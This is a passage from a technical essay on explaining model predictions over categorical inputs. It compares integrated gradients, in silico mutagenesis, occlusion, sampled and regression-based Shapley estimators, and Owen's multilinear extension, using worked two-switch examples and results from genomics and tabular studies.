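where poly(b) has the letter b at every position and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.25 and b = G, a position that held an A ends as 75% A and 25% G. Along the path, the entry for b rises by β and the entry for the original letter j falls by β. Adding the integrated-gradients scores of these two entries gives

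estimated change = β × average of (∂f/∂x_ib − ∂f/∂x_ij) along the path

Four such paths, one for each letter, cover all 3L mutations. Valencia and Hendrix judged the estimates by their correlation with the real effects, and the factor β doesn't change that correlation. Estimating the size of an effect requires dividing by β.

The small function shows the effect of β when both switches start on and move towards off. After division by β, the estimated losses are 5 − 2β for a and 4 − 2β for b. As β approaches 0, they approach 5 and 4, which are both the gradient values and the real replacement effects. At β = 1 they are 3 and 2, the ordinary integrated-gradients scores. A longer path includes the effects of changing other positions at the same time, which is an error when the question concerns a single mutation. But a short path misses bends in the output. If the hump 18a(1 − a)b is added to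 the function, the gradient gives a loss of −13 for a, and β = 0.25 gives −7.5, which is closer to the true value of 5 but still has the wrong sign.

Because theory does not settle the best β, Valencia and Hendrix chose it by comparing the estimates with full mutagenesis on 412 RNAs. The best value was 0.25 for the more accurate network and 0.1 for the other. Both beat the first-order estimate and a version of ordinary integrated gradients that runs from x to a vector with 0.25 in every entry and subtracts the score of j from that of b. On that path, the entry for b rises by 0.25 and the entry for j falls by 0.75, so the formula as printed adds 0.25 times the average slope for b to 0.75 times the average slope for j, when it should compare the two slopes. If the slopes stayed at (2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.4) along the whole path, the formula would give 2.175 instead of 0.3 for the effect of replacing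 A with the fourth letter. Its poor results are therefore little evidence against integrated gradients in general.

The more accurate network's effects were much harder to estimate from gradients. Even its best estimates matched the real effects less well than the simpler network's worst. Averaging over many RNAs hid much of this difference. When Valencia and Hendrix averaged the size of the effects by region of the molecule, the estimated and real profiles had correlations of 0.830 for coding RNAs and 0.969 for noncoding ones, compared with 0.997 and 0.996 for the simpler network. So an average profile can be nearly right even when the scores for a single RNA are unreliable.

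Unstable training does not explain the difficulty, because real replacement effects agreed better between retrained copies of the more accurate network (median correlation 0.857) than between copies of the simpler one (0.526). Damaging the signal that starts a protein, or creating an early stop signal, barely changed the simpler network's predictions, but in the more accurate network it sharply lowered the predicted chance that an RNA is coding. Such all-or-nothing effects are hard to predict from a gradient, and Valencia and Hendrix suggest that making a model more complex may make its gradient estimates poorer.

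The method processed about 52,000 RNAs in slightly more than a day on one graphics processor. The researchers estimated that full mutagenesis would have taken 7 to 22 times as long. They recommend the method for a first pass over large collections, after comparing its results with those from actual nucleotide substitutions in the model being used.

### Later findings

The simplex correction is now a standard remedy. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, a review from the laboratory that proposed the correction, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) list gradients pointing off the simplex as a known source of noise that it reduces. They also warn that a network can predict well even if its output doesn't vary smoothly between neighbouring sequences, which makes gradients unstable even after correction.

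Some newer measures still use uncorrected slopes. *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements* (2025) measures how strongly the prediction at one position depends on the letter at another. One of its alternative measures replaces the model's lookup table with a one-hot encoding, computes the 16 slopes between the four input letters and the four predicted ones, and keeps the one with the largest absolute value. Adding a constant to all the input slopes can change which one that is, so the correction could affect this measure.

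A broader comparison gives less reason to trust any single map. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, applied five methods to three large DNA models that they had trained to predict where five proteins bind. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. They also masked the highest-scoring letters first and measured how fast the prediction fell. Integrated gradients and in silico mutagenesis did relatively well on this test, but neither did so consistently. Part of the disagreement is expected, since mutagenesis measures the effect of single replacements, while integrated gradients divides the total change in the prediction from a baseline among the letters.

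For two of the five proteins, every method, including in silico mutagenesis, almost always missed the known binding sites. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the overall mix of letters confounds the explanations. Mutagenesis measures exactly how each replacement changes the model's prediction, so it missed these sites because single mutations there changed the prediction less than mutations elsewhere. A model might rely on the mix of letters or detect the same signal in several places, so that changing one letter makes little difference.

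Zhou and colleagues also surveyed 3,575 papers that interpret models in genomics, using a language model to extract the details. They found that 86% used only one method and that most showed between one and three successful examples. Since a few successful examples are so common, the real-DNA examples in the 2023 study of the simplex correction are weaker evidence than its tests on artificial sequences.

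Researchers still use both approaches. *Transformer models in genomics* (2026) describes in silico mutagenesis as the closest match to what experimenters mean by the effect of a variant, but notes that it takes a lot of computation for whole genomes. The software package *CREsted* (2026) computes scores from gradients and from predictions on altered sequences. Schreiber's toolkit *Tangermeme* (2026) offers mutagenesis and DeepLIFT/SHAP, which replaces gradients with differences from a reference sequence. He found that common implementations of DeepLIFT/SHAP give wrong scores without warning when a network contains an operation they don't support. The scores then no longer add up to the change in the output, and his toolkit warns the user when the gap is too large.

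## Replacing category values and averaging over samples

Measuring the effect of replacing one real category with another requires no derivative and does not depend on how the model behaves on mixtures of categories. Methods that use these effects therefore work for a neural network, a set of decision trees or a system that outsiders can only query. They require many model runs, because the effect of a replacement depends on which other features have already changed.

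### One replacement at a time

Occlusion, the simplest such method, replaces each feature in turn with its baseline value and records how much the output drops. This takes n + 1 runs for n features. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, describe it for networks with zero as the baseline. For a category, the baseline has to be another category or a mask token. In the function of two switches, occlusion assigns 5 to a and 4 to b, which are their replacement effects.

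Occlusion fails when features can substitute for each other. If a spam filter outputs 1 for any message that contains "prize" or "winner", and a message contains both, removing either word alone doesn't change the output, so both words score zero.

Removing both words at once would reveal their role. But a message of 50 words has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and any number of words might be redundant together.

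### Averaging over the orders of switching

The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 method for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game, measures each feature's effect at every stage of the change from baseline to input. We start at the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one by one, and credit each feature with the resulting change in output. We repeat this for every possible order and average the credits. In the spam example, the word switched first gets the full point. Each word is first in half of the orders, so each scores ½.

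The function of two switches has only two orders:

| Order | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1 − 0 = 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| b, then a | 5 − 0 = 5 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

For n features, write v(S) for the output when the features in the set S have their actual values and something else stands in for the rest. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

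where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before it and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it.

The credits in any single order add up to the whole change in output, so their averages do too. Shapley values therefore satisfy completeness. Ancona and colleagues show that no other method satisfies completeness along with a few other conditions. Two of these are that a feature that never affects the output must score zero, and that two features with interchangeable roles must score the same.

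Integrated gradients also gave the scores (3, 2) for the formula a + 4ab. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that Shapley values and integrated gradients agree whenever a formula contains only single features and products of different features, as the multilinear extension of a table does. They disagree on x₁x₂². With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), integrated gradients give x₁ one third and x₂ two thirds, while Shapley values give each one half. If x₂ can only be 0 or 1, squaring it changes nothing, so the extra credit that integrated gradients give x₂ comes entirely from inputs that cannot occur. Similarly, adding the hump 18a(1 − a)b to the running example changed the integrated gradients to (0, 5), but the Shapley values remain (3, 2).

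An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the n features, which takes 2ⁿ model runs. That is 1,048,576 runs for 20 features, and Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 25 features. Inputs with more features require sampling.

### Sampling the orders

Permutation sampling replaces the average over all orders with an average over randomly chosen ones:

1. Run the model on the baseline and on the input, and set each feature's total to zero.
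2. Shuffle the features into a random order.
3. Starting from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values in that order, and run the model after each switch.
4. Add each change in output to the total of the feature that has just switched.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T orders, then divide every total by T.

Every order starts at the baseline and ends at the input, so those two runs are shared and each order adds only n − 1 new ones. With T orders, the total is T(n − 1) + 2 runs. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026), which uses the method to value training examples, rounds this to Tn. The estimate is unbiased, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

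In the running example, the credit to a is 1 or 5 with equal probability, so it has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of the average credit over T orders is 2/√T, which is 0.2 for 100 orders, 0.1 for 400 and 0.02 for 10,000. With 100 orders, the average will usually lie between 2.6 and 3.4. For a real model, s/√T estimates the standard error of a feature's average credit, where s is the standard deviation of its T credits. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders. For a text of 50 words, 400 orders already take 19,602 runs.

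Checking completeness does not show whether T is too small, because the scores from even a single order have the correct sum. One order yields (1, 4) and the other (5, 0), and both pairs add up to 5. A report of sampled scores should therefore include the standard errors, since features whose scores are within sampling error of each other may change rank on the next run.

Stopping early can save runs but introduces bias. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* describes a version that stops an order once a contribution falls below a threshold and assigns zero to everything after that point. This suits training data, where adding more examples eventually stops helping. It would give wrong credits for a + 4ab. When b comes first, its credit is 0, so the procedure would stop and a would get 0 instead of 5. The average credits over both orders would be (0.5, 2), which sum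 to half of the total.

A safer improvement is to follow each order with its reverse. In the running example, any such pair contains both possible orders and gives exactly (3, 2). With more features, some error remains, but pairing usually reduces it. Pairing also helps the methods that use regression.

### Fitting a regression to the runs

In permutation sampling, a run contributes to the scores of at most two features, the one that has just switched and the one that switches next. KernelSHAP uses every run for every feature, and Sarpong and Commey call it the default for arbitrary models. It fits an additive formula to the outputs, with one coefficient for each feature. In the notation of Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, the coefficients φᵢ minimise

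Σ μ(S) × [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ]²

where the outer sum runs over all sets except the empty and the full one, and the inner sum runs over the features in S. The coefficients must add up to the total change in output. The weight μ(S) is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose |S| − 1 items from n − 2, so it is largest for very small and very large sets.

For the two switches, both weights are 1 and the task is to minimise (1 − φₐ)² + (0 − φ_b)² with φₐ + φ_b = 5. The solution is φₐ = 3 and φ_b = 2. This fit overestimates both outputs by 2 points because an additive formula cannot reproduce an interaction, but the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The regression gives the Shapley values for any model if it includes all the sets.

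KernelSHAP reduces computation by using only a random sample of sets. Its estimates have some bias, which disappears as the sample approaches all 2ⁿ sets. If the outputs are additive, a few more sets than features are usually enough.

Most implementations sample sets of features in pairs, each set with its complement, which contains all the other features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works so well by proving that Shapley values depend only on the differences between v(S) and v of the complement. In the running example, the difference is 5 − 0 = 5 between both switches and neither, and 1 − 0 = 1 between a alone and b alone. The score of a is therefore (5 + 1)/2 = 3, and the score of b is (5 − 1)/2 = 2. *PolySHAP* contains a related proof that KernelSHAP with paired sets gives the same estimates as a regression with an additional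 coefficient for every pair of features, so paired sampling accounts for two-way interactions without extra computation.

Newer estimators fit more flexible functions than an additive formula. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a simple function g to the sampled outputs, calculate its Shapley values exactly, and use sampling only to estimate those of v − g. Adding the two gives the Shapley values of v. They let g be a set of decision trees, for which fast exact algorithms exist. Their most careful version uses separate runs to train g and to correct it, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

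With 40 runs per feature, this method's squared error, averaged over eight datasets, was 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's, and 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, a refinement of KernelSHAP that samples all set sizes equally often. Permutation sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so it would need about 11 times as many runs to match the new method. However, two datasets account for about 86% of permutation sampling's average error, and on a real-estate dataset the new method was hardly better. With few runs per feature, KernelSHAP was more accurate than the new method.

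Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues propose OddSHAP, which applies regression only to the differences between complementary sets and adds the interactions that seem to matter most. They compared it with ten alternatives on eight models, with about 100 runs per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.50, compared with 2.62 for Witter and colleagues' method, 3.25 for Leverage SHAP and 5.62 for permutation sampling. With 10,000 runs, Leverage SHAP's squared error was 6 to 62 times OddSHAP's on seven of the models. With fewer than ten runs per feature, OddSHAP falls back on a tree model and has no clear advantage.

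Six of those eight models are sets of decision trees, which favours estimators that fit trees. On a language model with a 14-token input, OddSHAP's squared error after 1,440 runs was 13 times lower than that of permutation sampling but only 1.7 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. Witter and colleagues' method did slightly better than OddSHAP. An exact calculation would have taken 16,384 runs, which is feasible for a small model.

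Other changes to the sampling have helped less or have not yet been shown to help. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement*, modified KernelSHAP so that it never draws the same set twice, and found that it performed about as well as an existing improved version. *ShaplEIG* (2026) criticises earlier estimators for fixing their sampling scheme in advance, and uses Bayesian experimental design to choose which sets to evaluate.

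### What stands in for a removed category

All these estimators approximate an average of v(S), so the user must first choose how to compute v(S) when a feature is missing. A fixed baseline always replaces the missing feature with the same reference value. Marginal sampling takes the missing values from a random record in the data and averages the model's outputs over many such records. Conditional sampling does the same but uses only records that match the input on the features in S.

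Correlated features show how much this matters. Suppose that among 100 records, 80 have both switches off, 10 have only a on and 10 have both on. No record has b on alone, as if b were an extra that customers can buy only together with a. For the input (1, 1) and the function a + 4ab, the results are as follows:

| What replaces a missing value | v(∅) | v({a}) | v({b}) | v({a, b}) | Score of a | Score of b |
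|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Marginal draw | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1 | 5 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Conditional draw | 0.6 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

The average output over all records is 0.6. For v({b}), the marginal draw keeps b on and takes a from any record. Since a is on in 20 of the 100 records, the average output is 0.2 × 5 = 1. The conditional draw uses only the 10 records with b on, all of which also have a on, so the output is always 5. The conditional draw reverses the ranking because b being on implies that a is on, and b gets credit for that information.

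A fixed baseline requires the least computation, with one run for each set, and is useful for making a specific comparison. An applicant who wants to know why she got 40 points when a typical applicant gets 70 needs a comparison with that typical applicant. Witter and colleagues prefer a fixed baseline to conditional draws because it takes less computation and the scores are easier to interpret. However, categories rarely have a neutral value. A feature that already has its baseline value scores zero, so if the baseline occupation is "teacher", occupation can never explain a teacher's score.

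Marginal draws don't rely on a single reference. Their scores are the fixed-baseline scores averaged over all the records. In the example, the baseline (0, 0) gives (3, 2) and applies to 80 records, (1, 0) gives (0, 4) and applies to 10, and (1, 1) gives (0, 0) and applies to 10. The average is (2.4, 2), as in the table. But each set now needs many runs. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues averaged over 50 background records for their models of tabular data.

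Koenen and Wright (2024) argue in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* for taking reference values from the data's own distribution. They trained networks on artificial data with 20 features, only 10 of which affected the outcome. Methods that averaged over many reference records separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones better than methods that used only the feature means. However, inputs built from real reference records can still be unrealistic. The marginal draw combines b from the input with a from other records, so the model runs with b on alone, which never happens in the data.

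Conditional draws avoid such combinations. Suppose the model's output for b alone were 10 instead of 0. The output for every record would stay the same, but the fixed-baseline scores would change from (3, 2) to (−2, 7) and the marginal scores from (2.4, 2) to (−1.6, 6). The conditional scores would stay at (1.2, 3.2). This is a good reason to prefer conditional scores if the model might behave erratically on inputs absent from its training data.

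But conditional scores can be nonzero for a feature the model doesn't use, as in the earlier example of an applicant's gender. If the output were equal to a, the scores would be (1, 0) with the fixed baseline, (0.8, 0) with the marginal draw, and (0.4, 0.4) with the conditional draw.

Conditional scores are also hard to estimate. For categorical features, *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) starts by counting the records that match the input on the features in S. That works for a few features with a few categories each. But twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, so most large sets of features will have few or no matching records. The user then has to rely on a model of the data as well as the model being explained.

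### Switching one-hot columns together

With a one-hot encoding, software can easily treat each column as a separate feature by mistake. Suppose the baseline colour is red, (1, 0, 0), and the input is blue, (0, 1, 0). Switching only the second column gives (1, 1, 0), which is both red and blue, and switching only the first gives (0, 0, 0), which is no colour. The method then loses its main advantage over gradients, which is that it runs the model only on valid inputs.

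Adding up the column scores afterwards does not generally fix the problem. If a is encoded as two columns, with a₀ = 1 when it is off and a₁ = 1 when it is on, then a₁ + 4a₁b and (1 − a₀) + 4(1 − a₀)a₁b agree on every valid input. With the first formula, a₁ scores 3 and b scores 2, as before. With the second, the four points from the product term appear only after a₀ switches to 0 and both a₁ and b switch to 1. Each of these three switches comes last in a third of the orders, so each column gets 4/3 of a point. a₀ also gets one point from the first term, which brings the total for a's two columns to 11/3 instead of 3.

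The scores for a's columns now add up to 3.67, and b's score has dropped to 1.33 because a was split into two columns, even though b's encoding stayed the same. Treating a₀ and a₁ as one feature that switches in a single step gives (3, 2) for both formulas. If a model is purely additive in its columns, adding up their scores is harmless with a fixed baseline or marginal draws, because there is no interaction to divide.

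*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up column scores "a common misconception". It recommends the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value that considers only the orders in which the columns of each feature switch consecutively. For the second formula, this gives a₀ 2 points, a₁ 1 point and b 2 points, so the columns of a correctly add up to 3.

Conditional draws never produce a colour that is both red and blue, but adding up separate column scores can still give wrong results. Amoukou and colleagues prove that, with such draws, switching the columns as a group gives the category the score it would have without encoding and keeps the other features' scores correct. Adding up separate column scores guarantees neither. In a small constructed model, the sign of the summed score depended on whether they used a one-hot encoding or dropped one redundant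 column, and it was often wrong.

The effect also appears in real data. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, trained a random forest on census records to predict income from marital status, type of employer, race and education. They compared grouped scores with summed ones for 5,000 people, and the two methods ranked the features differently in 10% of cases. For one person, education looked important when they summed the scores of its columns but unimportant when they grouped the columns. They caution that the 10% figure will vary with the data.

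The remedy also reduces the number of model runs, because four features with ten categories each count as 4 features instead of 40. It applies to any encoding that spreads a category over several numbers. For example, the ten entries of a shop's embedding must switch together, and so must the digits of a category number written in binary.

### Whether a model has a unique set of Shapley values

Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, object that a model has no Shapley values until someone makes these choices. The Shapley formula needs an output for every incomplete input, but a model accepts only complete ones. They call a rule that supplies the missing outputs a lift, and point out that many lifts are possible and that it is not obvious which is correct. One lift they consider sets v(S) to zero for every incomplete input, which gives all features equal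 scores whatever the model does. They contrast Shapley values with integrated gradients, which give a single answer for any smooth model and any two inputs.

They make an exception for models that handle missing values themselves, since passing "not available" to such a model is a natural way to remove a feature. However, if applicants who leave their occupation blank default more often, the model may have learned to associate a blank with higher risk, and the score for "teacher" will then include the benefit of having stated any occupation.

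The objection is correct, as the table above shows with three different pairs of scores for one function and one input. But the comparison with integrated gradients is uneven, because "any two inputs" already includes a baseline. Once the baseline is fixed, v(S) is the model's output with baseline values replacing the missing ones, and the Shapley values are unique too. Feng and colleagues describe both methods as explaining the difference between a point of interest and a reference point. They add that Merrill and colleagues' own method uses Shapley values with a baseline wherever the model's output jumps.

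Integrated gradients also depend on the baseline. Koenen and Wright trained a network on data in which one feature averaged 2 and added its own value to the outcome. The feature's average contribution was about 2 with a baseline of zero, but about 0 when the baseline was the feature's mean. With the mean as the baseline, the feature looked irrelevant in a record where its value was typical. They conclude that differences in the baseline cause much of the disagreement between attribution methods.

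For categorical features, integrated gradients require choosing both a baseline and a way to extend the model continuously between categories. Shapley values need only a valid baseline, provided the columns that encode each feature are grouped.

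## Building a path integral from valid inputs alone

Integrated gradients are hard to apply to categories because their path passes through points such as "a is 60% on", where the model's output may be meaningless. If we instead treat 0.6 as the probability that a is on, the model receives only inputs in which a is fully on or fully off, and its average output over many such inputs changes smoothly as the probability rises. Integrating the gradient of that average from the baseline to the input gives the Shapley values.

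### The multilinear extension

Give each feature i a probability pᵢ. Switch the feature to its actual value with that probability, independently of the others, and otherwise leave it at its baseline value. The expected output is

F(p₁, …, pₙ) = Σ v(S) × (product of pᵢ for i in S) × (product of 1 − pᵢ for i not in S)

where the sum runs over all sets S and v(S) is again the output when the features in S have their actual values. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, introduced this function for cooperative games and named it the multilinear extension, because it changes in a straight line when one probability moves and the rest stay fixed. If every probability is 0 or 1, nothing is random and F equals the model's output.

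In the function of two switches, let p be the probability that a is on and q the probability that b is on. Two of the four outputs are zero, which leaves

F(p, q) = p(1 − q) × 1 + pq × 5 = p + 4pq

This equals a + 4ab, but it is computed only from the model's outputs at valid inputs. F(½, ½) = 1.5, for example, is the average of the four outputs 0, 1, 0 and 5, so the model never has to process a switch set to ½. Adding the hump 18a(1 − a)b to the model therefore leaves F unchanged, although it moved the integrated gradients from (3, 2) to (0, 5).

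As Pollmann and Staudacher (2026) note in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, Owen also showed that F is the only multilinear function that agrees with v on every set. With two switches, for example, the four outputs fix F at the corners of a square. Because F is linear in each switch when the other is held fixed, the corners determine its values along the edges, and the edges determine its values inside. Any two models that agree on the valid inputs therefore have the same F.

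Since F is linear in pᵢ, its slope is just the rise from pᵢ = 0 to pᵢ = 1:

∂F/∂pᵢ = F(with pᵢ = 1) − F(with pᵢ = 0) = E[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is a random set of the other features, each present with its own probability, and E is the average over such sets, so the slope is feature i's average replacement effect. We can estimate it by drawing a set, running the model with and without feature i, subtracting, and averaging the differences over many draws. The model doesn't have to be differentiable. In the example, the slope for a is 1 + 4q, because switching a on adds 1 when b is off and 5 when b is on.

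### Owen's diagonal formula

Now raise all the probabilities together from 0 to 1, so that each equals t. Owen proved that integrating the slope along this diagonal gives the Shapley value:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂pᵢ (t, …, t) dt

For the proof, take a particular set S containing s of the other n − 1 features. On the diagonal it comes up with probability tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ, so over the whole path the effect v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) gets the weight

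∫₀¹ tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ dt = s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

This is a standard integral (the beta function), and its value is the weight of S in the Shapley formula.

Random arrival times give another way to see the result. Suppose each feature arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, so all orders of arrival are equally likely. If feature i arrives at time t, each other feature has already arrived with probability t, independently of the rest. The slope at t is the average effect of feature i arriving at that time, and integrating over t averages this effect over all arrival times.

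The slopes on the diagonal are 1 + 4t for a and 4t for b, so

φₐ = ∫₀¹ (1 + 4t) dt = 3

φ_b = ∫₀¹ 4t dt = 2

As with integrated gradients, completeness follows from the chain rule. The attributions sum to the change in F between t = 0, where it equals v(∅), and t = 1, where it equals the full output.

The diagonal formula doesn't reduce the computation needed for an exact calculation, because each slope is still an average over 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, timed both formulas on a dataset with 15 features, using one of their two models. The ordinary Shapley formula took 11.58 minutes and the diagonal formula took 11.51.

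### The slope at one half

The slope at the midpoint, where every probability is ½, is the Banzhaf value, a feature's average replacement effect when all sets of the other features are equally likely. In the example it is 1 + 4 × ½ = 3 for a and 4 × ½ = 2 for b, the same as the Shapley values. Banzhaf and Shapley values always match when there are two features, because the slope is then linear in t and its average equals its value at the midpoint.

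With three features, the Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three switches are on, and 0 otherwise. A switch affects the output only if exactly one of the others is on, which has probability 2t(1 − t) when each is on independently with probability t. Integrating this from t = 0 to 1 gives each switch a Shapley value of ⅓, while evaluating it at t = ½ gives a Banzhaf value of ½. The Banzhaf values lack completeness because they add up to 1.5, while the output rises by only 1.

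The Banzhaf value also measures something somewhat different from the Shapley value. In a text of 50 words, coin flips nearly always leave between 14 and 35 of the other 49 words in place, so the Banzhaf value measures a word's effect when about half of the other words have been replaced. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every possible number of other words left in place, from 0 to 49.

### Sampling along the diagonal

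The diagonal formula leads directly to a sampling procedure:

1. Draw t at random between 0 and 1.
2. Switch each feature to its actual value with probability t, leave the others at baseline, and run the model.
3. For each feature in turn, flip that feature alone, run the model again, and record the output with the feature on minus the output with it off.
4. Repeat T times and average each feature's differences.

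One draw costs n + 1 runs and yields one difference for every feature. Pollmann and Staudacher prove that the estimate is unbiased and that its variance for feature i is

(1/T) × (Σ w(S) [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]² − φᵢ²)

where w(S) is the Shapley weight of S. For a in the example, this comes to 4/T.

Permutation sampling has the same variance per order. In a random order, the set of features before i also has probability w(S), so both methods average draws from the same distribution. Permutation sampling needs slightly fewer runs, with n − 1 new ones per order. Its scores also always have the correct sum, whereas one draw from the diagonal can give (5, 4) or (1, 0). The diagonal's incorrect sums do have a small advantage, because a gap lets the user see that T is too small. Pollmann and Staudacher conclude that drawing t brings no benefit over drawing sets directly with probability w(S), since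 the two are the same estimator.

Spacing the values of t evenly reduces the variance. Okhrati and Lipani (2020) call this Owen sampling in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (it is unrelated to the Owen value for grouped columns). They tested it on a neural network that predicts credit card default from 15 features. With 2,000 samples, the mean squared error was 0.56 millionths for permutation sampling and 0.32 millionths for Owen sampling. It fell to 0.12 millionths when they used each random set together with its complement.

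An even grid introduces a bias, which Pollmann and Staudacher demonstrate with the three switches above. At t = 0, ½ and 1 the slopes are 0, ½ and 0, and their plain average is 1/6 instead of ⅓. A finer grid or better weights reduce the error. Simpson's rule, which Liu and colleagues use, weights the middle point four times as heavily as each end and gives exactly ⅓ here. Drawing one random t from each of T slices of the interval from 0 to 1 avoids the bias, and in Pollmann and Staudacher's tests it was about as accurate as the grid.

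Okhrati and Lipani's comparison favors their method, because they paired sets with complements but didn't pair orders with their reverses. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, tested both kinds of pairing on decision-tree models for six datasets, using the same number of replacement effects for each method. Permutation sampling with reversed orders had the lowest error of the existing methods on every dataset, including sampling along the diagonal with or without complements.

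Fixing how many sets of each size to draw also works better than fixing t, since a given t can produce a set of any size. Pollmann and Staudacher found this approach the most accurate in all five of their tests, two on games and three on trained models. However, it needs enough draws to cover every set size for every feature. In one game with 100 players, it became reliable only at about 70,000 runs.

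Liu and colleagues combine a grid with sampling by set size. On the 15-feature dataset, their method took 14.7 seconds instead of 11.5 minutes and reproduced the exact ranking of the top seven features. But their v(S) is the accuracy of a model retrained on the features in S. The scores rank features for a whole dataset, and the times include retraining, so neither result shows how well the method would explain a single prediction.

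For someone who only wants the numbers, I see no reason here to prefer the diagonal to paired permutations.

 The formula's main use is in showing what a path integral means when its path consists of probabilities.

### What the user still has to choose

The multilinear extension removes the arbitrary choice of how the model behaves between categories, but v(S) still depends on the rule for replacing missing values. Each rule has exactly one multilinear extension, but the mathematics does not determine which rule to use. For the earlier table of 100 records, the extension is p + 4pq with the fixed baseline, 0.6 + 0.8p + 0.4q + 3.2pq with marginal draws and 0.6 + 2.4p + 4.4q − 2.4pq with conditional draws. Integrating the gradient of each along the diagonal gives the three pairs of scores in that table.

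Independent switching can also produce combinations that nobody would write. Suppose the input is "the surgeon closed the wound" and the baseline is "the banker closed the account". Switching the two differing words independently gives the two originals, "the surgeon closed the account", which is fine, and "the banker closed the wound", which is odd. If 12 words differ, there are 4,096 combinations, and only two are the original texts. Every word is in the model's vocabulary, which is an improvement over a blend of two embeddings, but the model may still behave erratically on the whole sentence, which affects the scores.

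The other drawback is the amount of computation. Each draw takes n + 1 runs, so a long text needs thousands of runs, whereas each step of integrated gradients covers all the words at once.

### How this differs from integrated gradients

Integrated gradients follow the same diagonal but use the network's own extension. Game theorists call the result the Aumann–Shapley value, which Aumann and Shapley developed in the 1970s for games with a continuum of players, each with an infinitesimal effect. Merrill and colleagues describe integrated gradients as a way of computing it. At t = 0.6, each feature is fully present with probability 0.6 in the Shapley calculation, whereas exactly 60% of every feature is present in the Aumann–Shapley calculation.

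Cutting the features into pieces connects the two. Divide the move of each switch from 0 to 1 into m equal steps, let the steps of a and b come in any order that keeps each switch moving upwards, and average the credits over all such orders. For the model with the hump, a + 4ab + 18a(1 − a)b, the scores work out as

a: 3/m

b: 5 − 3/m

With m = 1, each switch flips in a single step, and the scores are the Shapley values, 3 and 2. With m = 2, the model also processes inputs with switches set halfway, and the scores are 1.5 and 3.5. With m = 10 they are 0.3 and 4.7, and as m grows they approach the integrated gradients, 0 and 5. The scores change only because of the intermediate values, which a real switch never takes.

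The two methods agree on multilinear formulas such as a + 4ab. Feng and colleagues show that they still agree after adding any smooth function of a single feature, so a curve such as 1 − e⁻ˣ does not by itself make them disagree. They also agree when only one feature differs between the baseline and the input.

In networks built from ReLUs, the straight-path integral can easily disagree with the Shapley values. Feng and colleagues single out the maximum of two inputs, which such networks compute naturally. If a and b are switches that are both on, and the baseline has both off, the Shapley values of max(a, b) are ½ and ½. But the straight path follows the line a = b, where max is not differentiable and the computed gradient depends on how the function is written. If the ReLU's slope at 0 is set to 0, a + ReLU(b − a) gives all the credit to a, and b + ReLU(a − b) gives it all to b.

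In simulations with 10,000 training examples, Feng and colleagues found only modest differences between the two methods for a trained ReLU network when the true function was additive. This is only weak evidence that the differences would stay modest for categorical features. The simulated features took continuous values from −1 to 2, so the training data covered the region that the path crosses, which categorical data leave empty.

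A user can check for the problem by running the network at a few points on the straight path and comparing each output with the average output of valid inputs drawn at the same t. Halfway along, the model with the hump outputs 3.75, while the four valid inputs average 1.5. Such a gap means the path integral includes behaviour the valid inputs don't share. Matching outputs are weaker evidence that the problem is absent, because a term such as ab(b − a) is zero along the whole path and on every valid input, yet still shifts a third of a point of attribution from a to b.

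## Integrating gradients along a path between tokens

Many people still use integrated gradients for long texts and for coded records such as medical diagnoses, because each step covers every token at once. They do so even though the path passes through vectors that represent no word or diagnosis.

### The procedure for text and coded records

The path has to run between embeddings because the embedding table has no rows for fractional code numbers. The documentation for PyHealth, a Python library for models of medical records, warns about this problem for diagnosis codes.

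Write eᵢ for the embedding of token i and e′ᵢ for the baseline embedding at the same position. The procedure is then:

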